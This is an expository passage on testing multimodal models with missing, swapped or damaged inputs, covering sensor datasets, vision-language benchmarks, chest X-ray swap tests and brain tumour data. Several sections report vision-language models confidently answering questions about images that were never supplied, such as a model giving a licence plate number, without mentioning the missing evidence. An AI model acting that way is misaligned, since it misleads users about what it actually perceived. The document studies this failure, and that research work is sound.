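Mena and colleagues tested classifiers that recognise five everyday activities, such as making a sandwich, from 19 body-worn sensors. Performance hardly changed until about five sensors were missing. The table gives average F1 scores for some of the methods. FullCo and Co-Miss are the team's own methods, and the last row covers reference classifiers, each trained on one sensor.

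| Method | All 19 sensors | One missing | Several missing | Only one left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSensD+ | 79.5 | 79.4 | 74.9 | 57.0 |
| FullCo | 79.0 | 78.7 | 74.0 | 56.4 |
| Co-Miss | 78.1 | 77.7 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| DML | 76.0 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 60.5 |
| EmbraceNet | 71.0 | 70.7 | 62.2 | 35.1 |
| Single-sensor classifiers | – | – | – | 59.1 |

Mena and colleagues suggest that the sensors are redundant, meaning that several carry the same information about the activity. This is plausible because sensors on the forearm and upper arm often move together. The results also support it. All nine methods designed for missing data lost at most 0.4 points when one sensor was missing, although they differed by 28 points when only one was left. If better training were the main reason the first losses were so small, the weaker methods should have lost more when one sensor was missing.

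DSensD+ lost an average of 0.1 points over the 19 ways to remove one sensor. Unless removing some sensors improved the score, removing any single sensor lowered it by at most about two points, so no sensor was dominant.

These averages are much less informative about groups of sensors. Suppose a model lost 30 points whenever two particular sensors were both missing. With five of the 19 missing, only 6% of the combinations lack both, so the average would fall by less than two points. A model could therefore depend heavily on a pair of sensors even if its average score stays flat with up to five missing.

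The last column shows how well each method learned to use individual sensors. A classifier trained on one sensor scores 59.1 on average, while EmbraceNet scores 35.1 with one sensor left. Individual sensors evidently contain information that EmbraceNet doesn't use when the others are missing, even though its fusion step can skip missing inputs. DML scores slightly higher than the single-sensor classifiers. It trains a classifier for each sensor, so each one must work alone, and has them learn from one another's predictions.

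### Design choices and their cost on complete inputs

Training a classifier to work from each modality alone can make it worse when all modalities are available. Mena and colleagues also classified crops into ten groups from four inputs: optical satellite images, radar, weather and terrain shape. The table gives F1 scores. The baseline replaces missing inputs with zeros and averages the four predictions.

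| Method | All four | Without optical | Optical only | One left (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.6 | 56.5 | 56.4 | 31.5 |
| DML | 66.5 | 58.7 | 77.8 | 49.8 |
| Co-Miss | 79.9 | 67.8 | 78.5 | 54.7 |
| FullCo | 79.7 | 67.7 | 78.8 | 55.8 |
| Single-modality classifiers | – | – | 72.5 | 49.1 |

DML scores 11 points higher with optical images alone than with all four inputs. It averages the predictions from the four inputs, and the terrain prediction, which scores only 23.9 alone, probably pulls the average away from the right answer. FullCo also averages its predictions, but its training penalises errors in the average as well as in each prediction. It scores 79.7 with all four inputs and 78.8 with optical images alone, so on this dataset the extra robustness does not lower its score on full input. On the activity data, DML scores best with one sensor left but is 3.5 points behind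 DSensD+ with all 19.

The placeholder probably explains much of the baseline's poor result. With optical images alone, the baseline scores 56.4, while a classifier trained on those images scores 72.5. Three of the four predictions it averages then come from inputs that contain only zeros. Co-Miss and FullCo leave missing modalities out of the average. When Mena and colleagues removed the part of the training that prepares these methods for missing inputs, the average score with one modality left was still 53.4. Training on every missing combination, the computationally demanding part of Co-Miss, added only 1.3 points.

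Zheng and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which generates realistic signals by removing noise step by step, to repair heart recordings with missing data. The repairs raised Flex-MoE's AUROC from 0.706 to 0.744 when half of each channel's time steps were missing, but lowered it from 0.707 to 0.678, and its macro-F1 from 0.461 to 0.341, when half the channels were missing. The diffusion model worked on each channel separately, so it had no data to work from when a whole channel was missing. A model that used the other channels might do better, since all the channels record the same heartbeat.

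Reconstruction may be less promising for sentiment. RM-Net also learned to reconstruct missing stretches from the remaining input. For short gaps, its reconstructions explained 28% to 41% of the variation in the video features and 5% to 8% in the audio features. For text, they were no better than predicting a constant.

Several methods try to estimate how reliable each modality is and give the less reliable ones less weight. The evidence that this works is mixed. MRCF's F1 on CMU-MOSI fell from 73.3 to 69.9 when Meng and colleagues removed both the reliability estimates and the part of the network that uses them to control how modalities exchange information. They measured this with random moments missing from each modality, so the result doesn't show what happens when a whole modality is missing.

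In RM-Net, the learned weight for text rose slightly, from 0.531 to 0.548, as the missing share of the text grew from 10% to 90%, although it was supposed to fall. Removing the learned weighting increased the average error by about 0.005, which is no more than the variation between training runs. Training without incomplete examples increased the error by 0.0095, the largest effect of any component that Kong and colleagues tested.

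## Vision-language models tested without the image

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. On a multiple-choice question, the answer options act as classes, so the combination test needs little change. The tester asks the same questions with and without the image and compares the scores.

The text consists of the question and the answer options, and a tester can remove either. Testers usually keep the options, because without them the model has nothing to choose from.

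| What the model receives | What a score well above chance means |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | The model can answer, by some route |
| Question and options | The text is often enough, through general knowledge, hints in the wording or memorised answers |
| Image and options | Often only one option fits the image |
| Options alone | The right option stands out from the wrong ones |

Subtracting the score without the image from the score with both inputs gives what the image adds to the text, and subtracting the score without the question instead gives what the question adds to the image.

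Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, report the first three conditions for a benchmark about Polish culture and language. These are the accuracies of Qwen3.5-397B, the best of the 16 models they tested:

| Format | Chance (%) | Complete input (%) | Without image (%) | Without question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.4 | 65.9 | 29.1 | 56.0 |
| Yes/no | 50 | 83.9 | 54.2 | 51.5 |
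| Open-ended | 0 | 64.5 | 12.1 | 0 |

Chance accuracy is so low for multiple choice because a model must pick the right option in every rotation of the list. With four options, a random guesser succeeds with probability (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%.

On multiple-choice questions, removing the image costs the model 56% of its performance above chance, while removing the question costs only 15%. On yes/no questions, the losses are 88% and 95%. Under the rule used earlier, the image is dominant in the first format, but the model needs both inputs in the second. The pair interaction is about −19 points for multiple choice, a sign of overlap, and +28 points for yes/no, a sign of complementary information. (Both values use random guessing as the score with no inputs, although the options alone might give a higher one.)

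The answer format probably explains much of this difference. If a photograph shows a castle and only one option names that castle, a model can pick the name without knowing the question, whereas "yes" and "no" fit every photograph equally well. Kołos and colleagues had tried to prevent such shortcuts by revising multiple-choice questions that models answered correctly more than about 60% of the time without seeing the question text.

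### How much accuracy survives without the image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, summarise the test in one number:

mirage-score = accuracy without the image / accuracy with the image × 100%.

GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy on three medical and three general benchmarks when the images or video frames were missing. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99% and tended to be highest for the medical ones.

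The mirage-score doesn't correct for chance. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that got 70% with the scans and 50% without them would have a mirage-score of 71%, even though random guessing would also get 50%.

For three of the benchmarks, the paper gives enough detail to correct for chance. The last column below shows the share of above-chance performance that remains without the image, assuming five options per question on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM and four on MMMU-Pro.

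| Model and benchmark | With images (%) | Without images (%) | Mirage-score (%) | Above-chance share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 |
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |

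After the correction, Gemini 3 Pro loses most of its performance above chance on all three benchmarks. Its results also contradict one of the paper's main claims, that accuracy without images was always higher than the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, it got 32.1% without images, and adding them raised its accuracy by 36.7 points.

Even so, both models stay well above chance without images. Some of this accuracy may come from memorised questions, since the benchmarks are public and the prompts named them. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate when the prompt named the benchmark than when it didn't.

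### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer a benchmark's questions from the text alone. They took the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a language model that cannot process images, and trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed every general-purpose vision-language model in the comparison, and it outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 was released about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have already memorised the test questions.

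This model is a strong single-modality reference. Its results show that the questions and options contain patterns that predict the answer, perhaps because of how the benchmark's creators generated the wrong options. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source, so comparing them with the model is weak evidence of skill at reading X-rays. The larger models had not had this training either, so the results also don't show that they were using these patterns.

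### Telling the model that the image is missing

A tester can remove the image silently or tell the model that it is missing, and this choice of placeholder affects the score. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, accuracy was lower than with silent removal on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, silent removal gave the higher score in 23 subjects, asking for a guess gave the higher score in 5, and the two tied in 2.

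They conclude that the model works in a different mode when it behaves as if an image were present, and picks up patterns it would not use when openly guessing. That is possible, but the added instruction may instead have made the model reason less carefully, and they compared the two prompts on only one model. Either way, benchmark developers who screen out questions by asking a model to guess will miss some that it can answer without the image.

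Silently removing the image is the more realistic test of a failed upload, and models often don't notice that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images that did not exist, and the models answered more than 60% of them on average without mentioning a missing image or any uncertainty. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave the number of a Texas licence plate. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found rates of 57% to 75% for 14 models. This "mirage rate" is how often a model answers without relevant visual evidence, whereas the mirage-score compares how often it is right.

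### The cost of filtering out guessable questions

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this left 23% to 26% of the questions on three benchmarks.

Much of that loss would occur even if the text contained no clues to the answers. If three models guess independently among five options, the filter keeps a question only when all three are wrong, which has a probability of 0.8³, or 51%. It would therefore delete about half the questions in a sound benchmark.

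It also makes the remaining scores hard to interpret. On the 240 questions left in MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 got 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter keeps only questions the model got wrong from the text, so a model that sticks to its text-based answer after receiving the image scores zero on them. The low score suggests GPT-5.1 often did this, although the remaining questions may also be harder. Asadi and colleagues recommend the cleaned benchmarks only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

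### Questions that clinicians judged to need the image

Another approach is to select questions that nobody should be able to answer from the text alone. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, selected 175 questions from a set based on the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Clinicians agreed that each one required the image, and the text was often only "What is the diagnosis?" Each question had five options, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

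| Model | With image (%) | Without image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 61.7 | 37.7 |

GPT-5 loses 62% of its performance above chance when the image is removed, so it depends on the image more than on anything in the text. But its score without the image, 37.7%, is still far above chance, even allowing for a margin of error of about seven points.

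The answer options seem to account for much of the remainder. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%. Its accuracy with the image rose to 90.9%, because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out. Without the image, the model had apparently either inferred the likely answer from the original options or remembered the question along with its options.

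GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it mostly refused to answer, and the scoring counted each refusal as an error. Such a low score can be mistaken for extreme dependence on the image. Refusing is arguably the best response to a question that needs a missing image, so testers should report refusals separately from wrong answers.

The accuracy lost without images depends on the benchmark as well as the model. Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on the whole NEJM set, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on a similar set from the medical journal *JAMA*.

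### Why the answers must be paired

Two accuracies can be nearly equal although the model got different questions right. Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, checked for this with 2,579 illustrated questions from Japanese licensing examinations for 11 health professions. They gave each question to 20 models twice, once with its images and once without. The results for Hulu-Med 4B, a small medical model, were:

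| | Right without image (%) | Wrong without image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with image** | 14.8 | 8.3 |
| **Wrong with image** | 8.0 | 68.9 |

The model answered 23.1% of the questions correctly with the images and 22.8% without them, but removing the images changed whether the answer was right for 16.3% of the questions. A model that almost always ignored the images could have the same two accuracies, with 22.8% of the questions right both times, 0.3% right only with the image and none right only without it. Distinguishing the two models therefore requires comparing the results with and without the image for each question.

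The 16.3% doesn't prove that Hulu-Med 4B understood the images. If the model had guessed independently each time with the same accuracies, about 35% of the outcomes would have changed. The medical models as a group scored at chance on questions whose answer options were images, which also suggests that they gained little from the images. A tester can run the complete questions twice to measure how many answers change even when the input stays the same.

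GPT-5, by contrast, got 26.6% of the questions right only with the image and 3.7% right only without it, so adding the image corrected about seven answers for each one it made wrong.

Paired counts also show whether a small difference could be noise. Xun and colleagues describe images as harmful overall for Hulu-Med 14B. With the images, the model's answers changed from right to wrong on 9.7% of the questions and from wrong to right on 8.7%, or about 250 questions against 224. A gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

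Here too, the result depends on how refusals are counted. GPT-5 mini refused 20.3% of the questions when the images were missing. Images raise its accuracy by 23.1 points if refusals count as wrong, and by 12.2 points if the refused questions are left out. Leaving them out probably understates the gain, because it removes many of the questions for which the image matters most. When Xun and colleagues told the model to guess on questions it had refused, it got 24.5% right, close to the chance level of about 20%. Using that accuracy for the refusals gives a gain of 18.1 points.

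### Removing one shortcut can leave another

Most of these tests remove only the image, so they cannot detect questions that can be answered from the image and answer options alone. In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) checked 23 multiple-choice benchmarks both for this shortcut and for questions that can be answered without the image. They swapped inputs between samples, as in the perceptual score of Gat and colleagues, and compared four conditions: the correct pair, the correct image with a random question, the correct question with a random image, and both inputs random, which served as the baseline. For the main results, they combined the answers of three models from one family by voting.

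The text alone was often enough to answer correctly. When the image was replaced with a random one, accuracy was still 35 points above the baseline on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 26 points above it on GQA, which tests reasoning about photographs. On MMBench, a general test of visual abilities, the image alone was often enough, and accuracy with a random question was 41 points above the baseline.

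Madaan and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove text-only shortcuts have inadvertently strengthened image-only ones. This is plausible because a developer who deletes every question that a model can answer without the image will still keep those it can answer from the image and options without reading the question. The Polish benchmark shows that such questions can survive even a check for both shortcuts. However, the evidence for the conclusion comes mainly from comparing different benchmarks. A stricter test would measure both shortcuts in one benchmark before and after its developers revised it.

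Only four of the 23 benchmarks mostly required both the image and the question. Two of these, POPE and MME, ask questions about the same image with opposite answers, so a model that always gives the same answer for an image will get some of them wrong. Some of the four still had categories with shortcuts. In COCO, for example, the models could often use the text alone to answer questions about the relative position of objects.

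### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models still get many answers right without the image, and they rarely point out that it is missing. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,116 questions about laboratory results such as spectra and microscope images. Experts had removed or revised questions answerable from the text alone.

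Every model did worse without the images. Average accuracy fell by 14.5 points, from about 35.5% to 21.0%, which corresponds to a mirage-score of 59%. The size of the fall is approximate because some paired runs used slightly different versions of the input. Guessing accounts for some of the 21%, because many questions are multiple-choice. The models acknowledged the missing evidence and withheld an answer in only 9.2% of cases, although rates varied widely between models and the prompt asked for an answer.

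In the Polish benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 62.5% on multiple-choice questions with complete input, 47.7% without the question and 24.0% without the image. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 61.3%, 53.0% and 4.4%. Its much lower score without the image may mean that it guessed less accurately or declined to answer more often than GPT-5.4.

Removing the image can have a small effect when the user describes what it shows. *IMCBench* (Xenochristou, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations in which patients describe a skin problem and share a photograph. Removing the photograph lowered the advice's safety score, on a scale from 1 to 5, by an average of 0.18 points across four models, with the largest loss for Claude Opus 4.6. Removing the patient's health record lowered the score by 0.23. Because the description and the photograph share information, a small loss does not necessarily mean that a model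 ignores photographs.

### Whether the model or the benchmark is at fault

High accuracy without the image is mainly evidence against the benchmark, because it means that the text can predict the answers. The examination results support this. Among the six proprietary models that Xun and colleagues tested, images raised accuracy by 5.7 points on questions for physicians and by 39.8 points on those for public health nurses. The models were the same, so the questions must account for the difference. A physician's question often describes the patient in enough detail to suggest the diagnosis, while a nurse's question may ask about a chart without giving its numbers. (The nursing result rests on only 36 questions.)

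A model can do well without images and still use them when it has them. Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret the fall as a sign of brittle reasoning, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. But a model that ignored images would give the same answer both times, so its two accuracies could not add up to more than 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it must have used the image on at least 35% of the questions.

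A model that gives the same answer with and without the image may still have used the image, because the text and the image can both point to that answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats a comparison of the two answers only as a proxy for whether the model used the image.

Evidence that a model fails to use images is stronger when other models gain from the same images. On examination questions about chemical structures, images raised the accuracy of the proprietary models from 37.0% to 75.1%, but that of the medical models only from 18.8% to 25.8%. The images therefore contained information that the medical models failed to use. But those models also did poorly with text alone, so the small gain doesn't necessarily show hidden dependence on text. They may have lacked the chemistry knowledge or the Japanese to answer the questions with or without images.

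Describing an image that isn't there is a fault in the model, whatever the benchmark. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) shows that training can reduce it. Across versions of 10 models, the method lowered the rate of answers without valid visual evidence from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models no longer gave such answers to blank images, but a wrong image of the right kind, such as a different patient's scan, still sometimes fooled them. They also sometimes refused to answer when the image was valid, so developers who use this training should recheck accuracy on complete inputs.

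## Whether removing a modality measures dependence on it

Testers usually remove a modality by replacing it with a placeholder, which may not have appeared in the training data. A network trained only on real photographs, for example, might process a black square as a picture of a dark room rather than as a missing photograph. If the score then falls, the cause could be the missing information or the unfamiliar input.

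This objection applies mainly to low scores. An unfamiliar placeholder can easily cause errors but is unlikely to correct many, so a model that stays well above chance without a modality can do without it, at least on samples like those in the test. A low score may mean that the model depends on the modality, or only that the placeholder disrupted its predictions. Combination scores are therefore more likely to exaggerate dependence than to hide it.

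### Replies to the placeholder objection

Developers can make the placeholder familiar by including incomplete samples in training, but this produces a different model. Modality dropout raised the gesture network's accuracy without motion capture from 38% to 93%, so developers can learn little about the original network's dependence on motion capture by testing the one trained with dropout.

Dropout also leaves some combinations rare in training. If training drops each of ten modalities independently with a probability of 15%, about one sample in three million keeps exactly one modality. The model will be trained on every placeholder, but almost never on nine of them together.

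A tester can instead try several placeholders for the missing modality on the same model. If zeros, averages and noise all give similar scores, the result is probably not due to a quirk of one placeholder, though all three might be equally unlike the training data. If the scores differ, the table doesn't show which score to trust.

A reference classifier trained only on the remaining modalities shows how much of the loss was avoidable. In the task of matching pictures to sentences described earlier, 15.5 of the 20.3 points lost were avoidable. Lost information can't explain those 15.5 points, but the null input that replaced each picture might have confused the original network, which wasn't used to it. The reference network had trained with that input in place of every picture.

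*Do More Modalities Always Help?* looks for the cause inside the networks. For selected layers, the researchers found the input directions that produced the strongest responses in the network trained on text and images and in the text-only network, then measured the average angle between the two sets. Across 27 settings, larger angles in the layers that combine text and image were associated with larger losses when the image was missing (a correlation of 0.91, after scaling the results within each family of models). In the picture-and-sentence network, the angle was 16° in a cross-attention layer and only 2° in the final classifier.

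They also rotated the directions of one layer towards those of the text-only network. This improved performance when the image was missing and largely preserved performance on complete inputs. The text was the same before and after the edit, so the joint network must have been using it poorly before. But the edit could have worked by weakening a dependence on images, or by making the network more like one adapted to the null input.

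### Swapping X-rays instead of removing them

A tester can avoid artificial placeholders by substituting a real image from another case. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues did this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), using eight open-weight systems and 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Most questions were about whether a finding such as pneumonia was present. The other 696 were about whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray correctly.

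Five of the systems accept both images and text. Two language models received only the question, and a simple classifier built on a pretrained image encoder received only the image. The experimenters kept each question fixed and changed the image in eight ways. They removed it, replaced it with random noise or a photograph of a cat, blacked out one of three regions, or swapped it for another patient's X-ray with the same or the opposite label for the finding.

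Two rates summarise the swaps, both calculated on questions about findings that the system had answered correctly with the original X-ray:

- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share of these answers that stay the same after a same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share that change after an opposite-label swap.

A system that reads X-rays perfectly would score 100% on both. A high OFR is not enough by itself, because an erratic system might change its answer whenever the image changes. The swap specificity premium therefore subtracts the changes that occur even when the label stays the same:

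SSP = OFR − (100 − UAR).

Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its correct answers after opposite-label swaps and 25.7% after same-label swaps. The difference, 22.7 points, is its premium. The premium is zero for any system that answers from the question alone.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Correct answers kept with no image (%) | UAR (%) | OFR (%) | SSP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 72.2 | – | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
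| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | Declined to answer | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 42.4 | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 64.3 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | – | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(The image-only classifier answered only the 1,852 questions about findings. The premium can differ slightly from the value its two rates imply, because some systems did not answer every question.)

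In Lotfinia and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "Yes" whatever the image. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers when the image was swapped, but about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. Shuffling the images, as in Gat and colleagues' perceptual score, would mix same-label and different-label swaps and might show no loss of accuracy for either model. The separate rates show that LLaVA-Med's answers don't depend on the image, while Mistral's change with the image but don't follow the finding. The tests used a compressed 4-bit version of Mistral and a converted format of LLaVA-Med, so the results may not apply to the original releases.

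Removing a modality can give a misleading measure of a model's dependence on it. Qwen3-VL-32B's answers followed the label under the swaps, but it also kept 64.3% of its correct answers with no image, which on its own would suggest that it answers largely from the question. The model could still guess without an X-ray, and many of its guesses matched the answers it had given with one.

### What the model answers by default

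The choice of placeholder also had a large effect. Qwen answered "Yes" to 30.5% of the questions about findings when it received no image, but always answered "No" when it received noise or the cat. MedGemma-1.5-4B and Gemma-4-26B also always answered "No" with those two placeholders, whenever they answered. With noise or the cat, these three models kept only 25% to 41% of their correct answers. Gemma refused to answer 1,599 of the 1,852 questions with the cat, usually because there was "no chest" in the picture.

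Always answering "No" scores 0% on the 452 questions where the finding was present, and 53.6% on another 1,400 questions with a mix of present and absent findings. The mirage-score, which compares accuracy with and without the image, therefore partly measures how well a model's default answer fits the benchmark.

Balanced accuracy largely solves this problem on the 1,400 mixed questions. For each finding, the benchmark asks the same question about 50 X-rays that show it and 50 that don't. Without an image, a model cannot tell these cases apart, so its balanced accuracy must be close to 50% whichever answer it gives more often. Any system that clearly exceeds 50% with the images must be using them. Three of the five multimodal systems clearly exceeded 50%, as did the image-only classifier.

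Few benchmarks have this balance, so the swaps create it artificially. Every question gets one replacement X-ray with the finding and one without it, so a habit of answering "Yes" or "No" cannot raise the premium, though it can greatly raise ordinary accuracy. One of the text-only models scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present. On a separate set of 80 such questions, LLaVA-Med scored 100%, while three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%. On a balanced set of 200, two of those radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%.

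Swaps have limits too. The replacement X-rays matched only on the label, so a model could rely on something that often accompanies the finding, such as a medical device. They could also have been taken from a different angle. When Lotfinia and colleagues kept only cases where the angles matched, the premium was still 16.1 to 33.5 points for the systems that followed the label. Every system also stayed in the same category on 1,380 questions from a second hospital.

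A model with an OFR of about 50% may have used the new X-rays but interpreted some of them incorrectly, so the rate does not mean that it ignored half of them. The rate also varied between findings. The four systems that followed the label changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Three of the four changed less than 6% of their correct answers on atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung).

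### Measuring the effect of an unfamiliar input

Blacking out part of an X-ray gives a rough estimate of how much of an effect comes from the input being strange. For the 452 questions where the finding was present, radiologists had marked the region that showed it. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out that region and, separately, a rectangle of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest.

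| System | Correct answers changed with marked region hidden (%) | Correct answers changed with other region hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3 | 2.8 |

For Qwen, hiding the irrelevant mirrored region changed almost as many answers as hiding the marked one. A tester who hid only the marked region might attribute the full 17.5% of changed answers to lost evidence, when much of it may be a reaction to the black rectangle. The comparison isn't exact, because some findings affect both lungs, and the mirrored rectangle can then hide real evidence. A rectangle in a far corner of the image changed 9.8% of Qwen's answers.

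In the last row, hiding the marked region changed only 6.3% of the image-only classifier's correct answers, even though the image is its only input and its answers must depend on it. The classifier presumably found enough evidence elsewhere in the X-ray, as a model with duplicate sensors does when one of them fails. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores an input. The radiologists could also use evidence elsewhere in the X-ray, to different degrees. On 100 of these cases, hiding the marked region changed 38% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13% of another's.

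The combination test could use this kind of control. Besides replacing a modality with a placeholder, the tester could make an equally unusual change that leaves the evidence intact, such as adding a black border to a photograph. If the border alone lowers the score, some of the drop from replacing the photograph probably isn't due to missing information.

### When nobody did the test

Even with a perfect placeholder, artificially removing a modality isn't equivalent to never having collected it. Doctors don't order tests at random, so whether a patient had a scan can itself be informative.

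Suppose half of a clinic's patients are ill, and doctors order a scan for 80% of the ill patients and 20% of the healthy ones. A model could learn to predict "healthy" whenever the scan is missing. Among patients who never had a scan, this rule is right 80% of the time, because 80% of them are healthy. But if a tester removes the scans of patients who did have one, the rule is right only 20% of the time, because 80% of those patients are ill. The test would therefore greatly underestimate the model's accuracy on patients who never had a scan.

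The opposite error can also occur. A model that does not use this clue may do well on patients whose scans the tester removed and badly on patients who never had a scan, only because the second group is harder to diagnose. In Kamalov's dementia data, patients with incomplete records were considerably more likely to develop the disease than those with complete records.

MEDIQA-CORE, a 2026 brain tumour challenge, tested both kinds of absence. The inputs were MRI scans, microscope images of tissue (pathology) and the text of radiology reports. Entrants had to predict the tumour's molecular type, whether it was low or high grade, and its exact grade. The data come from the CoRe-BT collection, which covers 310 patients with glioma (a type of brain tumour), 95 of whom have MRI scans paired with pathology images and reports (Heras Rivera, Low and colleagues, 2026, *CoRe-BT*).

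One test set had 36 patients with all three inputs, and the organisers withheld one input at a time. The other had 18 patients whose pathology data had never been collected. Truong and Clark (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at MEDIQA-CORE-Task-1 2026*, report these macro-F1 scores, averaged over the three tasks, for their own system and the organisers' baseline.

| Test set | Available | Truong and Clark | Baseline |
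|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology collected (36 patients) | All three | 0.801 | 0.796 |
| | MRI and reports | 0.642 | 0.744 |
| | MRI and pathology | 0.720 | 0.512 |
| | Reports and pathology | 0.772 | 0.796 |
| Pathology never collected (18 patients) | MRI and reports | 0.493 | 0.797 |
| | MRI | 0.493 | 0.405 |
| | Reports | 0.229 | 0.744 |

With MRI and reports available, Truong and Clark's system scored 0.642 on patients whose pathology data the organisers withheld and 0.493 on patients who had none. The baseline scored higher on the second group (0.797) than on the first (0.744), so there is no sign that the second group was harder in general. The system trained with 50% modality dropout, and its fusion step gives a missing modality zero weight, so an unfamiliar placeholder is not an obvious explanation for the lower score either. The system had also seen naturally missing pathology in training,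 where 132 of the 183 patients had MRI but no pathology data.

Truong and Clark suggest that their system may have learned to give reports little weight when pathology is missing. The scores fit this explanation. In the second test set, adding reports to MRI left the system's score on each of the three tasks unchanged to three decimal places. With reports alone, it scored 0.127, 0.127 and 0.433. It would get the same scores by giving every patient the same label within each task, if 17 of the 18 patients were counted and the classes had suitable sizes.

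The difference between the two test sets could still be due to chance. For an ordinary accuracy of about 60%, the standard error of a difference between groups of 36 and 18 patients is about 14 points, nearly as large as the fall from 0.642 to 0.493. The gap between the two systems on the same 18 patients is larger, but the sample is still small. The paper describes the baseline as using only MRI and pathology, but its score fell from 0.797 to 0.405 when the reports were removed, so the version that produced these scores must have used the reports.

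A larger study of this kind would still have to separate the effect of differences between the patients from the effect of the information that missing pathology gives the classifier. A reference classifier trained only on MRI and reports could help, because it never receives any sign that pathology is missing. A change in its score between the groups would therefore reflect the patients. With natural absence, unlike artificial removal, researchers also can't calculate the loss for patients without pathology, because there is no score with pathology to compare.

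### A damaged input can be worse than none

A faulty microphone often still produces sound. A model that copes with silence may not cope with a damaged recording, which is more likely to mislead it.

Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, tested 14 models that accept text, pictures or video, and sound. They damaged the inputs of 273 multiple-choice questions in 14 ways, such as deleting words, adding visual noise and muting part of the soundtrack. They also removed each modality completely, using blank frames for missing video and silence for missing sound. These are some of the accuracies, with averages calculated from the published scores:

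| Model | Complete (%) | Blank frames (%) | Heavy visual noise (%) | Silence (%) | 70% of sound muted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 65.5 | 55.8 | 49.8 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 71.2 | 58.0 | 61.4 | 67.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.6 | 58.1 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 69.7 |
| Average of 14 models | 73.8 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 68.1 | 66.4 |

Models scored lower on average with 70% of the soundtrack muted than with complete silence, even though the partly muted soundtrack contains more information. For 12 of the 14 models, either muting or cutting out 70% of the sound lowered scores more than silence did. Lost information can't explain this, so the remaining fragments must have interfered with the models' predictions. The true effect may be larger, because human checkers rejected over half of the heavily muted clips as impossible to interpret, which probably left the easier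 questions in the comparison.

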